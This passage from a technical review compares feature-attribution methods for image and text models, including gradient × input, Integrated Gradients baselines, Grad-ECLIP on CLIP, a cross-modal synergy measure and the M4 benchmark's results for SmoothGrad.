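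By this reasoning, text maps can keep an "outline" too. Many older text classifiers receive one number for each word in the vocabulary, and that number is 0 if the word is absent from the text. Gradient × input then gives every absent word a score of 0 and nearly every present word a nonzero score, even if the weights are random. The difference between Inception and BERT may therefore come from how people encode pixels and words rather than from the nature of pictures or language.

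The measurements also explain part of the difference. Structural similarity can stay high when the outlines match, while cosine similarity falls to zero if the signs become random. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues used the same signed rank correlation for both images and text, the image correlations also fell to about zero immediately, as Adebayo and colleagues had found, with or without the multiplier. The text correlations varied more, but their median was near zero. The outline in the image maps is real, but by this measure images and text hardly differed. The samples were also tiny. The main results come from one image and one sentence, with ten random trials per layer, and the check on further inputs used ten of each.

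Random weights also affected the two networks differently. Infidelity is the average squared error in a map's predictions of how the output changes when the input changes. For Inception with the multiplier, it rose from 2.8 to as much as 12.7 million, probably because random weights made the network's output much more jagged. For BERT, it stayed near zero throughout, so an almost entirely random BERT scored as well as the trained one. Kokhlikyan and colleagues take low infidelity as a sign that an explanation is trustworthy. It may show that a map describes the current network well, but it can't show that the network has learned anything.

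### Missing pixels and missing words

The multiplier depends on the baseline, and neither kind of data has an obvious one. Every pixel value is a colour that could occur in an image. As Ancona and colleagues point out, a network can't distinguish a missing feature from a real one that happens to have the baseline value. The encoding also matters. They scaled their digits so that the background was −1 and the ink was 1, which makes their zero baseline a mid-grey and is why the empty middle of the 0 could get a non-zero score.

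Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. That is too sweeping, since zero can mean an average colour after rescaling, but the warning is fair when zero means black. A blurred photograph keeps the general colours and removes the detail, so it is a plausible image of nothing in particular.

Text has no equivalent of blurring an image. The zero vector can't be mistaken for a real word, but for the same reason the network was never trained on it. BERT was pretrained with a mask token, which worked better than the zero vector on the planted-token tests. But a mask still indicates that there is a word in that position, so it doesn't quite represent the word's absence.

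The path from the baseline to the input also differs. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, which a classifier may well recognise, but the midpoint between the zero vector and the embedding of "dull" usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren, whose work Liu and colleagues mention, adapted Integrated Gradients to this discrete space by keeping the path close to the embeddings of real words.

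### One model with two kinds of input

A better-controlled comparison explains one output of one model through both its image and its text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, did this for CLIP, which scores how well an image and a caption match. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its score is the cosine similarity between their output vectors. Grad-ECLIP works the same way for both:

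1. Take the token whose final vector represents the whole image or the whole caption.
2. Compute the slope of the matching score with respect to each number in the attention output for that token.
3. For each image patch or word, multiply these slopes by the vector that it contributes to the attention output, and add up the products.
4. Weight the result by how well the patch or word matches the token's query, and set negative totals to zero.

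Zhao and colleagues compute the weights in step 4 by rescaling the match scores to between 0 and 1, because the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few places. Match scores of 10, 8 and 2 become 1, 0.75 and 0, whereas a softmax would give 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. The slopes are true derivatives, but the map can highlight patches that received little attention weight in the model.

For a photograph with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", the method highlighted "dog" and "frisbee" in the text and the matching regions in the image. To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues removed and restored pixels or words in order of attribution and measured how often CLIP still found the right image for a caption. The table shows the average when restoring minus the average when removing, so higher is better:

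| Method | Image maps | Text maps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | −0.046 | −0.278 |
| Attention rollout | −0.065 | −0.017 |
| Attention weights times gradients | −0.017 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.033 | 0.030 |

The image test changed up to half the pixels and the text test changed up to five words, so the sizes of the numbers aren't comparable between columns. The ranking of the methods is more informative. The two methods that use gradients came first and second for both images and text, while the other two swapped third and fourth place.

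The best maps used different numbers of layers in the image and text encoders. For images, the last layer alone was best, and adding up the maps of the last eight layers lowered the score from 0.033 to −0.183. For text, adding up the last eight raised the score from −0.006 to 0.030. Zhao and colleagues think that the earlier image layers contain less meaning and add noise. A setting that works for images can therefore fail on text, even when both encoders are transformers in the same model.

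They also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Their accuracy rose from 67.6% without the maps to 80.0% with them. But the questions with maps always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) made a similar comparison using models that answer questions about pictures. They ranked the same methods by how well they identified important image patches, and again by how well they identified important words in the question. Across three models and three datasets, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. They attribute this to redundancy between the image and the question. If the model can guess from the words alone that there is a tennis racket, deleting the racket from the picture doesn't change its answer, so a correct image map looks unfaithful.

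The image test may also have been too weak to rank the methods. When one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, was asked whether an object was present, every method, including a random map, scored between −0.003 and 0.007 on the image. Scores on the words ranged from −0.03 to 0.26. On a dataset designed to require the picture, the correlation between the image and word rankings rose to 0.50, though with so few methods this could still be chance.

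Ky and colleagues propose a measure that removes image patches and words together. It takes the model's confidence with both removed, subtracts the confidence with only the patches removed and with only the words removed, and adds the original confidence. If the model needs both, this gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If either alone is enough, it gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The scores, averaged over many amounts of removal and including a matching test that restores the features, were 0.102 for AttnLRP, 0.090 for gradient × input, 0.089 for Integrated Gradients and 0.073 for a random map. Integrated Gradients used only five steps, which may have lowered its score.

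### Separating the data from the architecture

Inception and BERT differ in almost everything, so comparing their maps can't show whether differences come from the data or the network. CLIP's image and text encoders are more closely matched, but in the text encoder each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in the image encoder every patch can attend to every other.

Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a benchmark from 2023, come closer to separating the two causes because they tested transformers on both images and text. They added up each method's results on several faithfulness measures, standardised within each network. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad compare as follows:

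| Networks | Data | Integrated Gradients ahead of SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 convolutional networks | Images | 4 of 5 |
| 4 transformers | Images | 1 of 4 |
| 5 transformers | Text | 5 of 5 |

Neither the architecture nor the data alone explains the results, because the two groups of transformers disagreed, and so did the two groups of image networks. Some of the differences on images were small. On text, the differences were large, and SmoothGrad came last of the six methods on all five networks.

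Image maps and text maps may differ because text is discrete. Adding noise to a word's embedding generally produces a vector that belongs to no word, whereas a photograph with added noise is still a photograph. Li, Du and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the right amount of noise is hard to find for embeddings. One could check this by trying many noise levels, and by adding the noise to an image transformer's patch embeddings instead of its pixels.

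The benchmark has no convolutional networks for text. A full experiment would train a convolutional network and a transformer on images, and the same two designs on text. Each design should have the same depth, normalisation, number of features and vector size for both kinds of data. ViT-B/16 and BERT-base are already close, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, though they place their normalisation layers differently. The maps would also need equivalent baselines, the same way of combining the numbers for each feature, and the same measures, with and without signs. The likely cause of the differences would be the data if the maps differed between images and text in both designs, or the architecture if they differed mainly between the designs.

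To isolate the effect of discreteness, one could also replace every image patch with the nearest entry from a fixed list of a few thousand patches, so that images, like text, consist of items from a vocabulary. If SmoothGrad then did as badly on images as it does on text, discrete inputs would be the likely reason it does badly on text.
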